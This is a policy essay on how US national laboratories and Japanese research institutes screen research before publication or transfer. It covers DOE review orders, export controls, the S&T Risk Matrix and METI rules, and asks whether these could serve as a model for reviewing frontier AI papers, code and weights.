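# Dual-use screening at US and Japanese national laboratories as a model for pre-publication review of frontier AI research

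## What is being screened: laboratory technology and AI research outputs

National laboratories in the United States and Japan publish most of what their scientists find, but reviewers usually check it first for information that the law restricts or that a foreign military or a criminal could use. They do this before a paper goes to a journal, before a foreign researcher gets access to a project, and before a patent application is filed. In this process, called pre-publication review, reviewers can clear, change, delay or withhold an output.

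Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day, share no such routine. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a survey of policy on openly released models, found no commonly adopted standard for when or how to release an advanced model. The Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026) reports that President Trump signed an order on 2 June 2026 under which AI companies may voluntarily give federal agencies access to certain frontier models up to 30 days before wider release. The order concerns models, but a research project can also release papers, code, datasets or just findings, and any of these might matter as much. Which AI research outputs, if any, should someone check before release, and can the national laboratories show how?

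The US national laboratories are the 17 research centres listed in the Department of Energy's *Office of Science National Laboratories*. Universities, nonprofits or companies run 16 of them under contract, according to the department's *Office of Laboratory Policy*, and the government runs the other, the National Energy Technology Laboratory. The nearest Japanese counterparts are public research institutes such as KEK, the high-energy physics organisation, which was set up as a shared institute for the universities. The education and science ministry funds KEK's major projects directly.

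### Meanings of "dual-use"

Technology-transfer offices and security officers mean different things when they call an invention "dual-use". *Programs Enabling Deep Technology Transfer from National Labs* (Arai, Fahim et al., 2022) uses the term in the commercial sense. The white paper, by authors from KEK, the US particle-physics laboratory Fermilab, the Japanese research institute RIKEN and elsewhere, is about getting physics inventions to market. One of its seven recommendations is "early identification of dual-use innovations", meaning inventions that have a second use outside the experiment they were built for. Its example is an AI algorithm that picks out anomalies in the data streaming from a particle detector and might also find customers in data analytics and autonomous systems. The paper recommends early identification because a laboratory can't afford to patent everything and has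 to work out which inventions have a market. It doesn't discuss export control or misuse.

The security sense of "dual use" has several definitions, some of which Harris (2016) compares in *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies*. European and US export rules applied the term to items with both civil and military uses, which makes dual use a property of the item. A 2004 National Academy of Sciences report on biotechnology focused instead on the user, since the same technique can serve human betterment or bioterrorism. A group at the University of Maryland also included research that might do harm by accident. For AI, the useful definition is broad and covers anything that can be used for both benefit and harm, or for both civilian and military ends. A definition limited to military use would miss, for instance, a tool that helps criminals break into hospital computers.

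A licensing officer reviewing the anomaly detector asks who would buy it, while a security reviewer asks who could misuse it and might wonder whether the same algorithm would help a military sensor pick a vehicle out of clutter. Both have to ask before publication, since a published description can spoil a patent claim and can't be taken back from a hostile reader. Both also depend on the inventor to explain what the invention does. At KEK, as Arai and colleagues describe, inventors must report inventions to an intellectual-property office, and a committee then judges their commercial potential. Fermilab has a similar disclosure step, and a security question could be added to the disclosure form.

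Researchers have less incentive to report a possible misuse, though, because they can expect a delay, whereas they may earn money from a second market. Fermilab inventors share half of the first $10,000 of an invention's net royalties each year and a quarter of anything above that; at KEK they can take 40% personally. A laboratory that used the technology-transfer process for security would see the work early, but it would have to give researchers another reason to report possible misuse.

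### Export control and the exemption for open research

Much of what laboratory reviewers enforce is export control law, which requires a government licence to send listed goods, software or technical information abroad. In the United States, the main rules for dual-use items are the Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers. *Part 734* defines the scope of these regulations, which includes "deemed exports": releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency.

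Laboratory staff can very easily transfer controlled technology. Berkeley Lab's *Export Classifications*, a guide for staff at one of the Department of Energy's laboratories, gives lab notes, user manuals, technical diagrams and unpublished know-how as examples of what a scientist might share, and warns that a meeting can be enough to transfer it. An individual who violates export controls can face a criminal penalty of up to 20 years in prison.

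The law makes an exception for fundamental research, meaning basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish. Without that exception, an American laboratory could hardly employ a foreign postdoc. The definition comes from National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*, which the Reagan administration issued in 1985 amid concern that the Soviet bloc was acquiring American technology. In 1982, a National Academy of Sciences panel led by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell, had concluded that a good deal of technology was reaching the Soviet Union, but that universities and open scientific communication accounted for little of the loss.

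The directive's policy was that the products of fundamental research should stay unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security required control, the funding agency was to classify the work, and it was to decide whether to do so before awarding the grant or contract. Agencies could not restrict unclassified fundamental research "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes".

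*Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, a commentary in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, reported that academics were relieved, but pointed to a loophole in the directive and its cover memorandum. The closing exception does leave room for export controls, because they rest on statute. A larger limit on applying the directive to AI is that it covers only federally funded work at colleges, universities and laboratories, and distinguishes fundamental research from proprietary research and industrial development. A company training a commercial model with its own money is mostly outside its scope.

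The export regulations contain two similar exclusions, which do apply to companies. Japan has its own exemptions for public and basic scientific information.

Under Section 734.7, unclassified technology or software is published, and so not subject to the regulations, once its owner has made it available to the public without restricting further distribution. This can be through a library, an open conference or a public website, and the usual reading includes model weights posted for free download. Sending a manuscript, dataset or algorithm to co-authors, editors or reviewers also counts as publication, provided the sender intends the material to become public if accepted.

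In a couple of narrow exceptions, US law already distinguishes between publishing a description and publishing a working artefact that a machine can use directly. BIS still controls files posted online that are ready to load into a machine tool or 3D printer to make a gun. A printed book of encryption source code is outside the regulations, but the same code in electronic form is subject to them unless it meets further conditions.

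Under Section 734.8, unpublished technology or software from fundamental research is exempt from the regulations if the researchers intend to publish it and haven't accepted restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. A mixed-nationality team can therefore discuss its results before the paper appears. The exemption doesn't extend to arms-related data, which falls under separate rules, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). The State Department, which runs ITAR, holds that no research on high explosives counts as fundamental, according to *Best Management Practices for Releasing ITAR Technology into the Public Domain*, guidance from NNSA, the Energy Department's nuclear-weapons agency.

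Pre-publication review sits awkwardly with section 734.8, since a researcher who needs permission to publish isn't free to publish. BIS allows for three kinds of review that leave the exclusion intact:

- a check for patentable material that causes no more than a temporary delay
- a sponsor's check that its own confidential information hasn't slipped in
- review of scientists at a federal agency or a federally funded research and development centre, under any appropriate system their employer has devised to control the release of information

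The last of these lets national laboratories screen for security and still claim the exclusion. Sixteen of the 17 laboratories have the legal form it specifies. The Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (2026) describes this form as a contractor-run centre with unusual access to government and supplier data, some of it sensitive. Such centres may also use their own tools, like the Department of Energy's Risk Matrix, which sorts research topics into green, yellow and red.

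An AI company that screens its own papers for dangerous content fits none of the three, so copying the laboratories' procedure would not automatically give it their legal cover. It could volunteer for review by the US government, and BIS would then treat the research as intended for publication once the company released it in line with that review. If the company instead withholds results on its own judgement, they can become subject to the regulations for as long as the restriction lasts. This would often have little effect, because being subject to the regulations doesn't by itself create a need for a licence. In November 2026 BIS also formally removed the one control-list entry written for AI model weights, which it had declined to enforce since May 2025 (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). But if the withheld work matched another entry,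 showing the draft to a foreign colleague could require a licence, even in the same office.

### What an AI project can release

A particle-physics group mostly releases papers, designs and data, while an AI group can release the complete working product as a file. The main kinds of AI research output differ greatly in what they let a recipient do.

| Output | What a recipient can do | What else the recipient needs | What control the developer keeps |
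|---|---|---|---|
| A bare finding: the news that something works | Aim their own research at it | Skill, time, usually computing power | None |
| A paper | Learn the method and try to reproduce it | The same, plus any details the paper omits | None over copies |
| Code | Run the method or adapt it | Hardware, data, supporting software | None over copies |
| A dataset | Train or test models on it | Storage and computing power | None over copies |
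| Weights: the learned numbers that make up a trained model | Run the model privately, retrain it, remove its safeguards | Hardware to run it | None over copies |
| Access to a running model | Send questions and get answers | An account | Can log, filter or cut off use |

The third column needs careful reading because putting something online doesn't make it usable. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes release from access, meaning the money, equipment and skill needed to use what is available. Code that depends on a company's private software libraries mostly can't be run outside that company. Model weights can't be run without suitable hardware. In early 2025, running Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on one's own premises took at least eight high-end graphics processors even in compressed form, or about $200,000 before the cost of servers. Moonshot's Kimi K3, a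 Chinese model from July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, its weights alone would fill 35 processors of the same type.

Those costs keep out casual users but would not stop a government or a well-funded criminal group, which can also rent the machines. Smaller derivatives are cheaper still. Solaiman and colleagues note that a reduced version of the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 runs on a personal computer. Once a model is on the recipient's hardware, the developer can no longer see what it is doing, and further training can undo its safeguards. A developer that hosts its model has much more oversight, because every question passes through its servers.

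One project can release all of these at once. The Swiss project behind *Apertus 1.5* (2026) published its weights and its training and evaluation code under a permissive licence and used only publicly available datasets, so a recipient with enough computing power could try to rebuild the model as well as run it. Other developers stagger their releases. Moonshot opened hosted access to Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published the weights eleven days later, according to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026); OpenAI waited 264 days after announcing GPT-2 in 2019 to publish the weights of its largest version. A reviewer can therefore treat a project's outputs separately, for example by clearing the paper before the weights.

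The classification of these outputs under existing law is only partly settled, and access to a running model is the hardest case. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to deny all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, access to two of them, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic switched off both models for all customers, as Bloomberg reported in *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The department ended the order on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026).

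*Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a Harvard Law Review essay published while the order was in force, doubted that answering a foreigner's question exports anything. It reasoned that handing over a model's weights probably does release technology, because the weights and architecture together are the whole working model, but a user of the hosted version never sees the weights or source code. The government's best reply is distillation, in which someone trains a copy of a model on its answers to a huge number of questions. But the regulations already exclude object code, the machine-readable form of a program, from deemed exports, even though an engineer can sometimes, with effort, reconstruct the source code from it. The essay argued that if this possibility doesn't make object code a controlled release, it is hard to see why distillation should make model access one.

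## How US national laboratories decide what may be published

Scientists at a US national laboratory must clear a manuscript with the laboratory before they publish it. At Los Alamos, which designs nuclear weapons, they submit it through an electronic system called RASSTI. *Export Control Overview* (Scarlett, 2023), a training course for Los Alamos staff, explains that the system numbers unrestricted documents meant for the public separately from documents the laboratory must control. Before a paper is published, specialists check it for secrets, technology that needs an export licence, and unpatented inventions.

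The checks come from Department of Energy orders, which bind the contractors that run the laboratories once the department writes them into the operating contracts. Order 241.1C, *Scientific and Technical Information Management* (2024), lists the checks most fully. Order 241.1D, which has the same title, replaced it in August 2026, but an older version stays in force at a laboratory until the department amends that laboratory's contract. Berkeley Lab's *Crosswalk of IT and Cyber Directives and Contract Clauses* still lists 241.1B, from 2016, so the laboratories may be working under three different versions.

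### From submission to sign-off

Order 241.1C lists the reviews without putting them in sequence. Security classification is the natural first review, since a manuscript containing classified information can't proceed as it stands. The Department of Energy's *Identifying Classified Information* (2014) requires reviewers to compare the text with written guidance on what is secret. UCOR, the contractor cleaning up part of the department's Oak Ridge site in Tennessee, explains the rule to its staff in *All materials within a classified subject area must be reviewed*. A "classified subject area" is any field for which such guidance exists, and even an unclassified document in that field needs review by a derivative classifier, someone with special training and a formal appointment.

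UCOR's classification office must then approve technical documents in those fields before they leave the company, according to *Be sure public release items receive appropriate reviews*. Federal regulations, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, require the head of the department's Office of Classification or an official with delegated authority to review papers that may contain classified nuclear information.

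This procedure works in fields such as warhead design, where someone has already written down what is secret. In a new field, a classification reviewer has little to compare a manuscript with. The same would probably be true for a manuscript on an AI method with no connection to weapons work.

The export-control review is broader. NNSA explains that Order 471.7 requires laboratories to check every document for export-controlled information before public release, and to remove any they find or get the control lifted. According to the Los Alamos course, unpublished technology counts as export controlled unless an exemption such as fundamental research applies. Its examples of work under the Commerce Department's rules include supercomputing, 3D printing and research on HIV.

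Reviewers can easily miss a controlled detail. The course describes a 2017 violation in which a Los Alamos employee put equation-of-state data, which describe how a material behaves under pressure and heat, into a paper on high explosives. The data came from a database that carried an export-control marking. Branches of the Defense Department owned the data, some of which weren't public, and the employee hadn't obtained the Pentagon's approval. The paper's topic might have alerted a reviewer, but only someone who traced the data to their source could have seen the violation.

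Order 241.1C also requires a check for patentable inventions. If a manuscript describes one, the laboratory can delay publication while it files for a patent.

Some unclassified documents still need protection under a law, regulation or government-wide policy. Reviewers mark these as controlled unclassified information, or CUI, a category that includes export-controlled technology and personal data. The Department of Energy's *DOE O 471.7, Controlled Unclassified Information* (2022) replaced the older "Official Use Only" rules with this system. The author of a marked paper can often cut the controlled passage and publish the rest.

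Under the 2024 order, final approval comes from a releasing official named by the laboratory, who must ensure that the reviews have taken place and that the document carries the right markings. *DOE O 241.1C Requirements and Guidance*, from the Department of Energy's Office of Scientific and Technical Information (OSTI), confirms that this official is responsible for ensuring the reviews happen before dissemination. The department's 2026 order gives the releasing official the smaller role of coordinating and confirming the submission of results to OSTI. It also no longer lists the individual reviews, though laboratories must still comply with the underlying rules on classified, export-controlled and other protected information.

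The orders are mainly meant to make research public. The 2024 version requires laboratories to make peer-reviewed articles available without an embargo, and the reviews are exceptions to a general duty to release research.

They also cover only recorded results, so a finding shared only in conversation would not go through this process. Draft manuscripts, preliminary analyses and communications with colleagues don't count as "scientific and technical information" under the 2026 order, although export law may still restrict who can see or hear them. The order's list of products includes papers, data and software, and software includes algorithms and source code. The list doesn't mention model weights, but it is open-ended, and a laboratory could reasonably treat them as software or data.

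### The Science and Technology Risk Matrix

A classification officer or export reviewer can stop a paper only if a law, guide or control list covers its contents. In a December 2018 memorandum on international engagement, the deputy secretary of energy called for a way to protect important emerging research that those controls didn't cover. This led to the Department of Energy's Risk Matrix. The current edition, *The Science & Technology (S&T) Risk Matrix* (2026), took effect in April 2026.

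It covers six areas: quantum information, high-performance computing, AI and machine learning, batteries, bioscience and biotechnology, and particle accelerators. A committee of the laboratories' chief research officers coordinates annual updates with the department. The 2022 revision focused on biology, the 2024 revision on quantum technology and the 2025 revision on AI.

The matrix protects economic and international competitiveness. It doesn't screen for misuse, and the department didn't intend it to duplicate controls based on national security. *Research Security at Department of Energy Labs* (Sherin, 2023), a presentation by an adviser to a laboratory director, places the matrix between unrestricted fundamental research and export-controlled work, with classified work at the far end.

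Its formal controls apply only to dealings with "countries of risk", currently China, Russia, Iran, Belarus and North Korea, and with their nationals. How strict they are depends on a topic's colour:

- **Green** topics raise no particular competitive concern and need no controls beyond the usual ones.
- **Yellow** topics might become red, or call for extra vigilance. They form a watch list, and each laboratory decides how to monitor them. It may restrict access or coach staff on what to share with people from countries of risk, but it doesn't have to.
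- **Red** topics could significantly harm critical US interests if a laboratory shared them with a country of risk without vetting and approval. The department also calls them "restricted".

A red project needs an access management plan that describes the restricted work, names the lead scientist, and sets out how the laboratory will protect intellectual property and whom it will notify before publication. If, for example, a Chinese citizen wants to join, the department's local office must first agree to consider the request. Someone must then explain in writing how the person's access would benefit the United States, counterintelligence staff do extra vetting, and an under secretary or their designee makes the final decision. The department recommends applying 45 days ahead. Visiting researchers at many of its large shared facilities, such as X-ray sources, are exempt from this process.

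At Berkeley, a scientist planning new work asks the division director for an initial determination, and the director brings in an expert on the topic if necessary. Berkeley Lab's *Research Data Security* says that most of its research isn't restricted. The laboratory also checks the matrix when it negotiates research agreements and when staff propose official travel to a country of risk, so it can identify a sensitive project long before anyone writes a paper.

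Reviewers colour a project by what it has already achieved, not by the performance its team hopes to reach, so they don't normally expect an early prototype to be red. They often use technology readiness levels (TRLs), which run from 1 for a basic principle to 9 for proven use, as a guide. In the accelerator tables, for instance, basic research at TRLs 1 to 4 is usually green, while many applied systems at TRLs 5 and 6 are yellow.

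The threshold for red is hard to set, and the battery section gives two versions of it. In one passage, only mature technology that beats the state of the art on at least one measure is red. In another, a mature project becomes red while it is still approaching the state of the art, so that all the valuable intellectual property is created under red controls. Laboratory experts make the final decision and can depart from the thresholds.

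It makes sense for reviewers to wait for battery technology to mature, because a promising laboratory cell is still far from factory production. They have less time with software, because once a new training method works in a demonstration, another well-equipped group may need only the code behind it.

The controls on red work are also temporary. The work doesn't count as CUI while scientists are doing it, although the access plan limits who can take part. Once they start drafting a manuscript, they mark it "CUI//SP-S&T Matrix", and the marking comes off when the laboratory approves the paper for release. The Department of Energy says the matrix controls information only for a certain period, "with the intention of it ultimately being released". In the meantime, the laboratory can file its patents.

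Before publishing finished red research, the laboratory must notify the office that funded the work and the office that oversees the laboratory. OSTI traces this duty to changes that the deputy secretary made in June 2023. The orders require notice but don't require either office's consent, and the approval steps are part of the laboratory's own review process. The matrix gives a laboratory no basis for keeping a dangerous result secret permanently. To do that, the laboratory would have to rely on classification, export control or some other legal restriction.

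Outsiders can't see most of the red criteria. The public tables have only green and yellow columns, and Berkeley Lab confirms that this version omits information about restricted topics. A few red rules appear in the text around the tables. In supercomputing, for example, reviewers should treat laboratory technology as red if it could improve performance or energy efficiency by orders of magnitude on important applications. The only public clues for AI are that research that uses restricted data for training is itself restricted, and that an AI security system close to deployment or sale can be yellow or red, depending on how much a publication would reveal about its capabilities.

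Leaving out the rest makes sense because a competitor could use a full list to choose which American projects to look at. But without the full list, an AI company can't simply copy the laboratories' rules for its most sensitive work.

### The criteria for AI

The AI section divides advances into improvements to AI in general and new capabilities in a particular field. It leaves the assessment of new capabilities to the field concerned, on the grounds that only specialists there can judge their economic value. A model that predicts battery life therefore gets its colour mainly from the battery tables. The main public criteria are as follows.

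| Type of work | Green | Yellow |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | Basic research that scientists would ordinarily publish, with no foreseeable harm to US commercial interests; research that funding terms or other agreements make public | Methods tailored to yellow data or fields; methods applicable to yellow fields that should make AI faster or cheaper and have significant economic interest |
| Software | Implementations of green algorithms | Implementations of yellow algorithms; code for commercially important hardware that should improve performance by an "order of magnitude" |
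| System libraries | Standard development, debugging and adaptation to new hardware | Improvements that should cut the cost of AI for yellow fields by an "order of magnitude" |
| Data | Readily available data that is neither yellow nor red in its own field; data that existing agreements make open | Yellow data and collections derived from it; methods that should produce an "order of magnitude" more data for yellow fields |
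| Models | Models of green data, simulations or experiments | Models of yellow data, simulations or experiments; models with yellow outputs |
| Agentic systems | Agents that work only in green fields | Agents with the task of exploring and operating in yellow fields |

The models row includes generative models and surrogate models, which are fast-running approximations of a slow simulation or a costly experiment. An agentic system carries out a task with some independence, such as by choosing and running a series of analyses.

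Deferring to the application works well for the specialised tools that laboratories often build. It is less useful for a general-purpose model, which might be used for crop genetics, battery chemistry and thousands of harmless subjects. Read literally, the rule would make a model yellow as soon as some of its outputs were yellow. Nearly every frontier model might then qualify, and a reviewer could learn very little from the colour about which ones deserved attention.

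The phrase "order of magnitude" normally means a factor of ten, but Appendix 2 deliberately leaves its meaning to reviewers. A twofold improvement might be ground-breaking in some areas, while others might require a tenfold improvement for the same effect. Reviewers must separate large but incremental advances from those that are potentially disruptive and economically significant. This discretion allows for differences between fields, but two laboratories could easily reach different answers about the same paper, and no one could tell from the public criteria which was right.

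Reviewers also have to watch for models that can do much more than their training data would suggest. The appendix compares two hypothetical materials models. One produces a handful of candidate materials after years of work by specialists, and gets a green label unless the materials themselves are sensitive. The other instantly produces equation-of-state data for previously unknown or highly valuable materials, and may deserve a yellow label once someone has demonstrated it. A reviewer who looked only at the topic would miss this difference, because both are materials research.

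For security research, the appendix distinguishes between a single technique and a complete system. Research on airport X-ray scanning is generally public, but the exact settings and thresholds used at checkpoints are secret. Similarly, a paper on one method of attacking or defending an AI model will most likely be green, because it has limited immediate impact. A security framework that combines existing methods, and that a company may soon deploy or sell, should be yellow or red to the extent that the work reveals what the system can do.

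Someone screening for misuse might well choose differently. A new attack that strips the safeguards from widely used models could do harm as soon as its author posted it, even without being built into a larger system. According to the appendix, the matrix "by design" doesn't consider security concerns such as dual-use technologies, or the effects of incorrect or deliberately biased models.

The biology tables don't fully follow that principle. Their yellow column includes AI systems for finding new chemical reactions "with significant dual-use applications", once researchers apply the systems in realistic operating conditions. It also includes controls for automated laboratory equipment that someone could use for "nefarious purposes". The keywords for AI in biology include toxin design, pathogen design and information hazards. Some of the specialists who wrote these entries evidently had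 misuse in mind.

Their criteria can also be stricter for safety work than for ordinary applications. AI-accelerated vaccine discovery and benchmarks that measure an AI system's scientific abilities are green, but safeguards against misuse that threatens national security and benchmarks that measure an AI system's risks are yellow. This is probably because a good test of whether a model can help someone make a pathogen contains clues about how to make one. An AI developer that adopted these categories would have to make sure the extra caution didn't keep useful safety results from the people who needed them.

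### An example: training at a tenth of the cost

Suppose a laboratory group invents a way to train language models to the same standard at a tenth of the usual cost. It has tested the method only on public text and wants to release a paper and the code.

A reviewer could reasonably call the paper green. It reports basic research of a kind scientists often publish, and Appendix 2 favours doing steady, expected work on AI techniques in the open. If the funding agreement already required public release, that alone would put the algorithm in the green column.

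But a tenfold saving is hardly steady progress, and the yellow column includes cheaper training methods that are "applicable to" yellow fields and have significant economic interest. A general method could apply to all of those fields. Almost every major efficiency gain becomes yellow if the reviewer counts any field where the method might work, but the paper stays green if the reviewer counts only fields for which the group has adapted the method.

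The code could get a different colour from the paper. A version optimised for the newest graphics processors might be yellow for its performance gain alone, because the table attaches no condition about yellow fields to that entry. The laboratory could then publish the paper immediately and review the optimised code more closely. Yellow is only a watch list, though, and nothing in the public matrix would automatically block the code's release.

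Suppose the group uses its method to train a model on a seed company's data, linking genes to yield in the company's best commercial crops. Under the biology table, validating such models and datasets is yellow if they have significant near-term commercial value. The adapted method and the trained model would be yellow too. If the project used unreleased company lines that were ready for immediate planting, the appendix indicates that it should be red. The laboratory would write an access plan, mark the draft paper, protect the intellectual property, notify the department's offices and eventually publish.

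The crop project gets the stricter treatment because a foreign competitor could profit from it. But the general method could be more dangerous, since a tenfold saving would also help a group train a model to design pathogens or break into computers. Under the public AI criteria, the reviewer doesn't have to consider this risk. An export-control or classification officer might raise it, but would need a control-list entry or written guidance that covered the method.

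### Munitions data and the Pentagon's review office

In February 2024, someone complained to a government hotline that NNSA's laboratories were publishing research in violation of the munitions rules (ITAR) and the Energy Department's own orders. Inspectors examined the complaint from May 2024 to May 2025 and couldn't substantiate it, according to the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Allegation Regarding National Nuclear Security Administration Laboratories Not Following Export Control Regulations* (2025).

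The inspection focused on four papers, three from Los Alamos and one from Lawrence Livermore, another weapons laboratory. Livermore's reviewers, including its classification and export-control offices, had found nothing export controlled in the laboratory's paper. Los Alamos reviewers had found ITAR information in all three of theirs, and the laboratory published them under an exemption.

The State Department's Directorate of Defense Trade Controls normally has to approve the export of technical data about items on the US Munitions List, even if the Energy Department paid for the research. Section 125.4(b)(13) of ITAR waives this requirement for data approved for release by either the "cognizant" government agency or a Pentagon office now called the Defense Office of Prepublication and Security Review. That office had approved the three Los Alamos papers.

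NNSA officials nonetheless thought the Pentagon office might be the wrong reviewer. They told the inspectors that the office had no authority to interpret ITAR or decide whether a paper contained ITAR information, and that they advised laboratories to go to the State Department. The laboratories replied that the regulation allowed them to use the exemption. NNSA hadn't issued specific guidance on the point, and its officials said they could advise the contractors but not order them to use a particular process.

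The laboratories seem to have the better reading of the exemption. NNSA's guidance says the State Department considers itself the cognizant agency for munitions-list data, but the exemption names the Pentagon office as an alternative, so that office's approval should be enough.

NNSA's stronger argument is that the Pentagon office's expertise is in reviewing publications for national security concerns, which is a different task from deciding whether ITAR covers them. This mattered less for the three Los Alamos papers, because the laboratory had already identified the ITAR information and needed only permission to release it. It would matter much more if a laboratory were unsure whether a paper contained ITAR information and relied on the Pentagon's approval to decide.

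The inspectors concluded that using the Pentagon office might be allowable but carried a risk. They recommended asking the State Department for an official opinion, and NNSA agreed to help its field offices submit requests by the end of 2025.

The inspection is limited evidence that the laboratories' reviews work. The inspectors chose the papers because of the complaint, and four papers are far too few to estimate how often reviewers make mistakes. The inspectors checked whether the laboratories had followed the rules, not whether publication had helped a foreign military.

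According to the report, Los Alamos sent the Pentagon office 94 of its 12,263 publications in 2024 (0.8%), and Livermore sent 96 of 1,202 in fiscal year 2024 (8%). These figures show how often the laboratories used one route to approval, not how much of their work was sensitive. They leave out papers that went to the State Department instead, and those that authors rewrote, withdrew or never submitted. They also don't show how many of the papers sent to the Pentagon needed changes.

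The comparison between the laboratories is unreliable too. They sent nearly the same number of papers, and the tenfold difference in percentages comes almost entirely from their publication totals. Both are large weapons laboratories, so they may well have counted different things as publications. A better measure would be the number of manuscripts that reviewers at each laboratory changed, delayed or withheld, with the reason for each decision, but the inspectors didn't report those figures.

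## How Japanese national research institutes screen technology

Japan's national research institutes mostly screen technology before a scientist shares it with a particular person, rather than before a paper is published. A researcher might need a government licence to show unpublished data to a visiting foreign colleague, but would not need one to publish the same data in a journal. This is because the Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act, the 1949 law behind Japanese export control, covers transfers to foreign recipients but exempts acts meant to make technology public.

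The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) administers these controls and explains them to scientists in its guidance on sensitive technology for universities and research institutes, *安全保障貿易に係る機微技術管理ガイダンス（大学・研究機関用）第五版* (2025). The National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST), a large public laboratory, applies the law through its own regulation, *国立研究開発法人産業技術総合研究所安全保障輸出管理規程* (2004). The April 2023 version of that regulation sets out each step.

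### From the list check to the licence

When AIST researchers want to export goods or provide technology to someone abroad, to a non-resident in Japan, or to certain residents, they first look into who the recipient is and how the recipient will use it. A list check (*gaihi hantei*) then determines whether the technology matches an entry on the government's control list. The researcher's department head confirms the result, and the head of AIST's economic security office gives the final confirmation.

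The researcher then needs approval for the transfer itself before signing a contract. Depending on the case, the approval comes from the department head, the head of the economic security office or AIST's vice-president. The approver must refuse if they think the technology could contribute to weapons of mass destruction or raises another export-control concern. The economic security office audits the departments that have made transfers, normally once a year.

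METI expects someone who knows the technology, usually a member of the research group, to do the list check and a second person to repeat it. The list has 15 categories, including weapons, nuclear equipment, advanced materials, computers and sensors. A cabinet order names the items and a ministerial ordinance gives the technical thresholds, so the researcher has to consult both. For example, the order names devices that use superconducting materials, but the ordinance limits this to devices with particular features, such as a resonant circuit above a certain quality.

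"Technology" here generally means information needed to design, make or use a listed item, but some technology is listed even when the related equipment is not. For example, equipment for one kind of ion-implantation coating is listed only if its beam current reaches five milliamperes, but the know-how for the coating is listed without that limit. A researcher who checked only the equipment could wrongly conclude that no licence was needed.

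A list organised around physical goods doesn't fit AI very well. None of the item headings in METI's 2025 summary of the list names AI or model weights. The research fields that METI says need particular care include robotics, simulation software, information security and high-performance computing, but not AI as such. A program that helps design a listed rocket engine could still match an entry, but a general-purpose language model probably wouldn't, even if someone could use it for the same job.

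The list also changes, usually every year, after countries agree on revisions to international export-control arrangements. METI describes a research institute that sent a microbial strain to a foreign university after the institute's classification system had cleared it. The government had recently added the strain to the list, but the institute hadn't updated its system. *Research Integrity and Economic Security at Universities* (Hamamoto, 2026) cites METI data for fiscal 2024 in which classification errors account for 52% of violations of the law. Hamamoto's company sells classification software, but METI also says that these errors account for many of the violations it sees.

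Technology that isn't on the list can still need a licence under the catch-all rule, which covers almost everything except food and timber. The rule depends on the destination, the use and the user:

- For 27 countries with strict export controls of their own, including the United States and South Korea, an institute needs a licence only if METI notifies it of a possible weapons use.
- For other countries, it also needs one if it learns that the recipient will use the technology for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or for certain long-range missiles and drones. If the recipient has worked on such weapons or is on METI's Foreign End User List, the institute must apply unless the technology is clearly for another purpose.
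- For conventional weapons, a revision that took effect in October 2025 applies similar tests to most of those other countries, but only for specified goods, such as machine tools and integrated circuits, and related technology. The tests cover nearly everything for ten countries and territories under UN arms embargoes.

The catch-all rule may suit AI better than the list does, because nobody has to foresee a dangerous technology and write an entry for it. An institute that knew a foreign missile programme wanted one of its trained models could need a licence to share it, even if no entry mentioned models. But a recipient can hide its purpose, and the rule's definition of weapons may not cover uses such as breaking into hospital computers.

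The rule also works only if researchers ask for a review. METI describes a university researcher in a field with high military potential who assumed that the procedures didn't apply. The researcher carried out experiments at an organisation on the End User List without consulting the export-control office. The weapons concern listed for that organisation matched the subject of the research, and the university had violated the catch-all rule.

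When an institute applies for a licence, METI considers whether the technology will reach the stated user, whether that user will be the one to use it and will manage it properly, and whether the use could threaten international peace and security. An individual who transfers controlled technology without a licence faces up to ten years in prison and a fine of up to ¥30 million. An organisation can be fined up to ¥1 billion. In either case, the maximum fine is five times the value of the transferred technology if that is larger. METI can also ban the offender from exporting for up to three years.

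### Residents under foreign influence

Like the United States, Japan treats some transfers inside the country as exports. Japan's rule depends on residence, while the American one depends on citizenship or permanent residency. A foreign national normally becomes a resident of Japan when they start work at an office there, or after six months in the country. An institute could once hire a foreign scientist and share listed technology with them immediately, even if a foreign government was still directing their work.

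METI closed much of this gap on 1 May 2022, as it had announced in METI's *安全保障貿易に係る機微技術管理ガイダンス（大学・研究機関用）を改訂しました* (2022). Providing technology to a resident now counts as providing it to a non-resident if the recipient falls into one of three "specified categories":

- people with an employment or similar contract under which they must follow the directions of a foreign organisation or government, or owe it a duty of care
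- people who receive, or have agreed to receive, benefits from a foreign government worth at least 25% of their annual income
- people who act in Japan on a foreign government's instructions or at its request

The categories apply to Japanese citizens too. A professor in Tokyo who also holds a post at a foreign university can fall into the first category, unless the parties have agreed that the Japanese university's directions take priority. According to Hamamoto, METI generally puts students on foreign-government scholarships in the second.

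The Japanese rule produces different results from the American one. A Chinese citizen on a work visa at a US laboratory may need a licence to see controlled technology, whatever their connections to the Chinese government. If the same person worked at AIST and had no such connections, AIST could share the technology without a licence. AIST would need a licence to share it with a Japanese colleague who received a quarter of their income from a foreign government. The Japanese rule more directly addresses the actual concern, foreign influence, but influence is much harder to check than citizenship.

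Institutes rely heavily on what people tell them. When they join, employees declare whether they fall into a category, and they must report later changes. The institute doesn't have to verify these declarations. If an employee lies and the institute has no other information, METI won't penalise the institute for a resulting transfer. For students it doesn't employ, the institute need only read the documents it normally collects, such as admission papers, and needn't ask further questions if those leave the matter unclear.

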